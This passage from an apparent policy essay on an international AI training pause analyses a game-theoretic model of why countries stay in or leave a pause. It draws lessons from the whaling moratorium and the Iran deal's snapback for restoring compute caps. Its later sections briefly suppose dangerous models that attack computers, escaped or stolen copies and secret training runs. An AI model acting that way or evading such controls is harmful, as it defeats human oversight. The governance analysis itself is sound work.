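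For a country with a *C* of 3, racing is worth only 0.33, so it stays. If several quiet years convince its leaders that the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 15%, racing seems to be worth 0.66, and they leave. They would switch once they believed the risk was just under 10%, even if the real risk had not changed. This calculation changes only their beliefs, but in the published model a smaller risk also means that racing brings less extra speed, so at 5% the country would be almost indifferent.

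The effect of a close rival is more complicated. The table shows the smallest *C* at which each country would keep pausing for different leads, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader, if the follower pauses | Follower, if the leader pauses | Leader, if the follower races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
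| 88% | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose *C* is 3 for both countries. When the leader is far ahead, it would pause whatever its rival did, but the follower would race because it would probably lose otherwise. If the follower catches up, it has more to gain from a mutual pause and would stay in it. But the leader would now pause only if it believed the follower was pausing too. A false report of a secret Chinese project could therefore do more damage when China is six months behind than three years behind.

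Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the race as a single decision. They expect that if countries could reconsider, pausing would make sense only until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from getting ahead. If the easiest safety problems are solved first, the reason to stay in the pause would weaken over time. The model also treats each country as one rational actor, although a ruling party may care more about the next election.

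They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. As evidence, they cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and an agreement the following year to form a network of national AI safety institutes. But both came while companies were releasing increasingly capable models. Under a pause there would be fewer alarming new models, and the fear might fade.

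### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling suggests that a promised review may not keep a pause legitimate. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the 20th century, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission voted by a three-quarters majority to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. In its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the Commission promised to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits "by 1990 at the latest".

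Several governments described the ban on commercial whaling as temporary. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) reports that Britain had said a year earlier that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita worked at a Japanese fisheries research institute and defends whaling.

Members could exempt themselves from the ban by objecting in time. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Japan and Peru later withdrew their objections, but Norway and Russia did not, so the ban does not bind them.

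The Commission's scientists spent about eight years developing a method for setting safe catches, and finished it in 1992. The method accounted for errors in the data and for environmental disasters. One leading member of the scientific committee said that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if they had to meet the same standard. The method would still have allowed some hunting of abundant species such as minke whales.

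In 1993 the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee unanimously recommended its finished method for setting catch limits, but the Commission did not adopt it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest at seeing unanimous advice "treated with such contempt". The Commission accepted the method in 1994, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* barred anyone from using it until an inspection system and other rules were in place.

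There was good reason to want inspections, because the Commission had learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales. The Soviet Union had broken the rules while remaining a member and without openly challenging them.

Whaling negotiators met more than 40 times but gave up on an inspection system in 2005. Morishita writes that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents proposed another. The opponents blamed the whaling countries for refusing to accept international observers on their ships or the costs of enforcement.

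Even if members had agreed on a system, replacing the zero catch limits would have required a three-quarters majority, which neither side had. In 2006 supporters of whaling passed a declaration, by one vote, that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but it had no legal force. In 2010 the Commission's chair and vice-chair proposed keeping the ban in the rules while allowing ten years of supervised whaling with smaller catches, but the members did not agree.

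Norway had already resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland rejoined the Commission in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the ban, and 19 governments objected to the reservation. According to *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection system were making progress. Iceland resumed whaling in 2006, after those talks had failed.

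Japan formally complied with the ban but never accepted it as permanent. It continued to kill whales under an exemption for scientific research and sold the meat, which critics called a sham, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Japan to exit whaling agreement* (2018). In September 2018 the Commission's members voted to keep the moratorium and rejected a Japanese proposal for limited commercial hunting. Three months later Japan announced it would leave, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

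The ban is still in force. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, several countries proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day (*International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). The three-quarters rule also obstructs opponents of whaling. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short at the same meeting (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*).

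### Broken promise or successful norm

Japan regards the whaling moratorium as a broken promise. In its official statement on leaving, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018), Japan argues that the Commission never properly considered changing the ban, despite a legal duty to do so by 1990. Morishita adds that members knew how to write a ban that did not depend on whale numbers. When they created a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean in 1994, they prohibited commercial whaling there "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales, wording that does not appear in the 1982 rule.

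The objections to whaling also changed. In 1979 Britain said it might consider a resumption of whaling if whale stocks recovered and killing methods improved. In 2026 a British minister called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" and wanted to end it worldwide, according to Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*. Counting whales can't settle whether killing them is wrong. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) argues that scientific advice usually loses influence once a dispute becomes a battle over values.

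But Japan's case has weaknesses. The 1982 rule required the Commission to consider new limits, not to adopt them. Britain's condition about killing methods may also still be unmet, since WAMC reports that harpooned whales in Iceland sometimes take up to two hours to die.

Supporters of the moratorium on commercial whaling can point to the fall in reported kills from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023 (Statista, *Whaling no end in sight*). The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) credits the ban with saving several species from extinction. Even after leaving the International Whaling Commission, Japan promised to calculate its catch limits with the Commission's method, according to the Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

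The moratorium shares the credit with an earlier ban and falling demand for whale meat. Humpbacks off eastern Australia have increased from just over 100 to about 50,000, but WWF's *International commercial whaling ban at 40* notes that an earlier ban had protected them since 1963. Japan's consumption of whale meat fell from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000 now. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because of weak demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026).

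Both readings are largely right. The moratorium lost legitimacy among the whaling countries, but most countries still complied, and whaling declined sharply. An AI pause would be less likely to survive such a loss of legitimacy. Giving up whale meat became easier as demand fell, whereas demand for better AI would probably grow. Whale populations can recover even while three countries hunt on a small scale, but one country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could make everyone else's restraint worthless.

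### Ways to keep support

The conditions for ending a pause can be both clear and strict. The whaling countries were willing to accept a very cautious scientific method, but the dispute over inspection rules continued. An AI treaty should therefore settle the safety conditions and inspection rules together. Once developers and inspectors have met them, governments should have to vote on a specific increase in the cap within a set period, such as six months. This would let governments reject the increase but prevent them from delaying the decision for decades.

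Nobody can count the catastrophes a pause prevents, but a treaty body could make some of the pause's benefits visible by publishing research progress. Each year, it could report how many of the alignment problems on its list researchers have solved and what dangerous behaviour they have found in permitted models. This could backfire if progress is slow. If researchers had solved only two of 20 problems after five years, many people would conclude that the pause would last for decades. But hiding the figure would give governments less reason to pay for more research, and the public would distrust the body once they learned it had hidden the figure.

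Sharing the benefits of existing AI would give countries a reason to stay in the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if this access is worth 0.1 to a country and ends when the country leaves, a country with a *C* of 3 would stay until it believed the risk was below about 7%, instead of about 10%. The benefit has to be something that others can withdraw, such as time in a shared data centre, because nobody can take back a model that a country has already copied. Shared access would do more to keep smaller countries in the agreement than the United States or China, which have many data centres of their own.

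Members could also promise that whoever builds superintelligence will share the gains. If building it first brought only 70% of the advantage assumed earlier, two evenly matched countries would stay in the pause with a *C* of about 0.8, half the previous figure. But nobody could easily enforce the promise against a country with superintelligence.

Scheduled reviews would help a pause survive changes of leadership, because a president who has voted to continue it is partly responsible for it. The whaling review shows that a deadline alone achieves little, so each AI review should end with a recorded vote on a specific proposal.

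### Whether a visible exit invites waiting

Cheating can be less attractive when governments can see how the pause will end. Suppose a secret project would need four years to overtake the permitted models. A government that expects lawful training to resume in three years would gain nothing from the project and might be caught. If it expects the pause to last 20 years, it could overtake the permitted models after four years and stay ahead for the remaining 16.

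But the same government may spend the three years preparing for a race, as it could if the pause had a fixed end date. If ending the pause instead depends on solving safety problems, waiting achieves nothing unless someone does the research. Each government might leave that work to the others, so the treaty should require every member with a large AI industry to pay a share of the cost.

Iceland's promise tied compliance to a visible exit. Iceland held off while the talks continued and resumed whaling in 2006, the year after they failed. This is weak evidence, because 2006 was also the earliest date Iceland had set for resuming. Japan stayed in the IWC for three decades while it tried to change the ban and left soon after its last proposal failed, though some experts thought it also wanted to save the cost of Antarctic whaling, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial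 whaling after pulling out of IWC*.

The two cases suggest that an exit can keep reluctant members in an agreement as long as they believe they might use that exit. Governments that want a permanent ban on superintelligence should therefore say so during the negotiations. Fewer countries might sign, but those that did would know what they had agreed to.

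## Putting the limits back after resumption

Governments may want to restore limits after letting training resume. A model that passed every gate could turn out to be dangerous, or a country could start training above the new cap. A *snapback* is a rule that restores lifted limits quickly, without requiring everyone to agree again.

Suppose a treaty raises the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, and a year later the United States wants the old cap back. Under a snapback clause, the old cap would return unless the parties agreed to keep the higher one. Without that clause, the United States would have to negotiate a new pause, which China could refuse. Sanctions, such as cutting off a violator's chip imports, punish the violator but may leave the cap where it is. A company can also stop again on its own, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but its rivals may keep training.

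### The rule in the Iran nuclear deal

The best-known snapback comes from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The sanctions were what could snap back, but the same voting rule would work for a compute cap. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out the procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
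2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The state that complained can stop the process by reporting that the problem has been resolved.
4. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

Normally, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Under the Iran deal's snapback rule, the UN Security Council votes on continuing sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact*, point out that one permanent member can restore the sanctions, although all five had to accept the rule at the start. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, complained that other countries could use the precedent against the United States.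 Sievers and Daws reply that the United States could veto any proposal for such a rule.

An AI treaty would likewise need American and Chinese consent to the rule only once. Drafters should get that consent before the cap rises, when a government eager to resume training has a reason to make concessions.

The right to restore sanctions on Iran also had an expiry date. It would end with the whole resolution on 18 October 2025, even if Iran was violating the deal, unless a snapback had been completed by then. Because the process took 30 days, anyone who wanted to use it had to start by mid-September.

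### Its use in 2025 and the dispute since

France, Germany and Britain began the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. France argued that Iran had exceeded every limit in the nuclear deal and restricted inspections. China blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and put economic pressure on Iran. Britain had offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but said Iran had not done so.

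On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE* (2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

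Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran returned. One objection, reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), is that the three European governments skipped a 35-day dispute procedure. The Europeans answered that they had opened that procedure in January 2020, according to a report by the UN Security Council (2025). In March 2026 Russia also argued that these governments had lost the right to use the snapback by violating the deal themselves, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. A similar question arose in 2020, when the United States claimed in a letter published by the UN Security Council (2020) that it could still trigger the snapback after leaving the deal.

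The dispute has crippled enforcement. The Council's sanctions committee had still not met a year after it was re-established, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee has no chair, and that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. In September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. In October the United States was trying to set up a separate monitoring body, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

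The reversed veto protected the return of the sanctions but not their enforcement, because appointing a chair, choosing experts and renewing a mandate each required new agreement. An AI treaty should therefore keep its inspectors working after the cap rises, with funding and a mandate that continue until the parties agree to end them. Inspectors would have to enforce the higher cap anyway, so they would already be in place if the lower one came back.

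### Adapting the rule to AI

| Part of the rule | Iran deal | Possible AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A participant reports a serious failure to keep commitments | A run above the cap, a dangerous permitted model or a refusal to admit inspectors |
| Who may pull it | Any state in the deal | The United States, China or the head of the technical body |
| Clock | Sanctions return after 30 days | Limits return within a day, followed by a 30-day review |
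| What returns | The old sanctions, unchanged | The old cap, adjusted for better algorithms, and limits on new models |

The trigger for restoring the limits has to cover more than violations, because a model can be dangerous even if everyone obeyed the rules. A government that invokes it should have to name a particular model, training run or site, but should not have to prove its case first, because the proof may be on the computers that inspectors need to secure.

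The treaty should name the parties that have the right to restore the limits. Each should keep that right until it leaves the treaty, and should be able to use it without going through a dispute procedure first. These rules would settle in advance the arguments that followed the Iran snapback. They would also let a government that has broken the treaty restore the limits, but the limits would apply to that government as well as to the others.

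A country that is behind might misuse the snapback to stop the leader. To discourage this, the expert council could examine the evidence during the 30-day review. If the council found the accusation unfounded, the higher cap would return and the accuser could not trigger the snapback alone for a year. Otherwise the limits would stay until the parties agreed to lift them.

The 30-day wait is the part of the Iran rule that least suits AI, because 10,000 H100 chips can finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in that time. An AI treaty should restore the limits first and debate the matter afterwards.

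Compute limits put back after a resumption would have to be lower than the original ones, because algorithms will have improved in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year for two years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to be reset to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to restore the original level of capability.

The accused country may also retaliate. The Security Council recorded Iran's warning that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A country accused of secret training might likewise respond to a snapback by expelling inspectors. It would have less excuse if the snapback restored the same cap for everyone and left any punishment to a separate decision.

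### What a restored cap cannot undo

Restoring sanctions on Iran did not remove its enriched uranium. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) gives the last known stockpile as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

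Restoring a compute cap would not remove the models that developers had already trained. Inspectors can lock up a model only if every copy is in a monitored site, which rules out models whose weights have been stolen or openly published. Published training methods would also remain available, making later violations cheaper. Even a locked-up model may already have written training data or discovered a better algorithm that others can still use.

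Governments could still restrict several things:

- **Further training.** A developer can make a finished model better at hacking with a small fraction of the compute used to create it. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which 10,000 H100s reach in about seven hours. A snapback could forbid any further training of models above the restored cap, except for approved safety repairs.
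- **Use for AI research.** This is the most urgent restriction if the model can help build a more capable successor. Scher and colleagues would begin chip monitoring by distinguishing the training of new models from the running of existing ones. That would not be enough here, because a model that designs algorithms and one that writes accounting software may use the chips in much the same way. Inspectors would need records of what the developer's staff ask the model to do, or the power to cut off their access.
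- **Public use.** Governments could withdraw the model, limit it to approved users or restrict how many copies run at once. This becomes more disruptive as hospitals and businesses come to depend on the model.
- **Large-scale use of escaped copies.** Control over large chip clusters would make it harder to run thousands of stolen copies, though someone with a few chips could still run one.

The trigger should determine which restrictions apply. If a model has attacked real computers, its developer should stop all use of it outside containment. If the problem is another country's illegal training run, there is little reason to take a safe model away from the public. Governments should still stop the model's use for AI research, since otherwise both countries may race to build the next one.

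### From violation to halt

A snapback prevents an illegal model only if inspectors detect the violation, governments respond and someone halts the run before it finishes. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a developer secretly plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 H100s. The run would take 116 days and cross the cap on day 12. The table shows how far the run would get before it was halted, using illustrative times in days.

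| Case | Detection after crossing the cap | Decision | Halt | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site, limits return first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 times the cap |
| Declared site, 30-day clock | 1 | 30 | 1 | 3.8 times the cap |
| Declared site, 35-day dispute procedure, then 30-day clock | 1 | 65 | 1 | 6.8 times the cap |
| Hidden site, limits return first | 120 | 1 | 14 | 10 times the cap (run finished) |

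At a declared site with good monitoring, the decision takes most of the time, so a faster legal procedure makes the snapback much more effective. Detection matters most at a hidden site. In this example, inspectors find the hidden site more than two weeks after the run has finished, which is too late for any voting rule to help.

The time available is *L* × (1 − 1/*k*), where *L* is the length of the whole run and *k* is its planned size as a multiple of the cap. The run in the table leaves 104 days. A run to ten times the cap that lasted four to six months, as Astra's training probably did, would leave about 110 to 165 days. But 100,000 H100s could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, leaving 26 days after it crossed the cap. A 30-day clock would then be too slow even if inspectors noticed the violation immediately.

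In the second case, the partly trained model has already used 3.8 times the permitted compute, so the halt must cover its saved copies too. If each country held a key to the other's AI chips, as Finke hopes, the halt itself could take minutes. The keys would help least at hidden sites, which would probably use chips without such locks.

If a lawful model turns out to be dangerous, its training is already over, so the snapback has to take effect before anyone steals the model or uses it to build a successor. A waiting period before the model can be used this way helps. If inspectors find a serious fault on day 60 of a 90-day wait, governments can lock the model up before it has contributed to the next one.

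### Whether easy snapback makes resumption worthless

Investors may not pay for a new data centre if one government can suddenly ban its main use. If there is a 20% chance of a snapback each year, a project that takes five years to pay for itself has a 33% chance of getting through those years without one. At 5% a year, the chance is 77%. Owners could still run permitted models on the chips, but they would want higher returns to cover the risk.

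The Security Council's resolution on Iran protects companies from punishment for business that was lawful before the snapback, and encourages governments to reduce the harm to them. It protects existing contracts only for work that the restored sanctions also allow. An AI treaty could similarly protect developers from punishment for having trained a model lawfully, without giving them a right to keep training or using it. A stronger guarantee would exempt models that might have caused the alarm from the restored limits.

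States have a similar objection. China might see little value in a higher cap if the United States could take it away whenever Chinese developers started to catch up. At the UN, China argued that American pressure had deprived Iran of the nuclear deal's economic benefits and left it "no choice but to scale back its compliance". China's account is partisan, and the pressure came from American policy rather than the snapback. Still, a country that never receives the benefits it was promised has less reason to comply.

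Governments may refuse to loosen limits if they cannot restore them. When the Security Council approved the Iran nuclear deal, the American representative stressed that the United States could trigger the return of UN sanctions if it believed Iran was cheating. This suggests that the ability to restore sanctions made it easier for the United States to accept lifting them.

A snapback might let governments loosen the limits earlier, because they could accept a higher risk that doing so is unsafe. Suppose a safe increase in the cap brings 1 unit of benefit and an unsafe one causes 100 units of harm. Without a snapback, the increase is worthwhile only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%. If a snapback would prevent the harm half the time, governments could accept a risk of about 2%, and if it would work 90% of the time, about 9%.

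Snapback therefore supports loosening limits earlier mainly where the effects can be reversed. Governments could allow a new model in monitored data centres sooner than they could allow its developer to publish the weights, because they could not withdraw the model after publication. The treaty should forbid publication for as long as governments might need to withdraw the model.

Governments' right to restore old caps could expire in stages, so that investors and states would know which training runs were unlikely to become illegal again. Once developers had used models trained at 10^25 FLOP safely for three years and the next step had passed its gate, governments would lose the right to restore the 10^24 cap. They could still return from 10^26 to 10^25, but going lower would require a new agreement. Expiry should be suspended while inspectors investigate an accusation, so that nobody can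 avoid a restored cap by stalling until the deadline.
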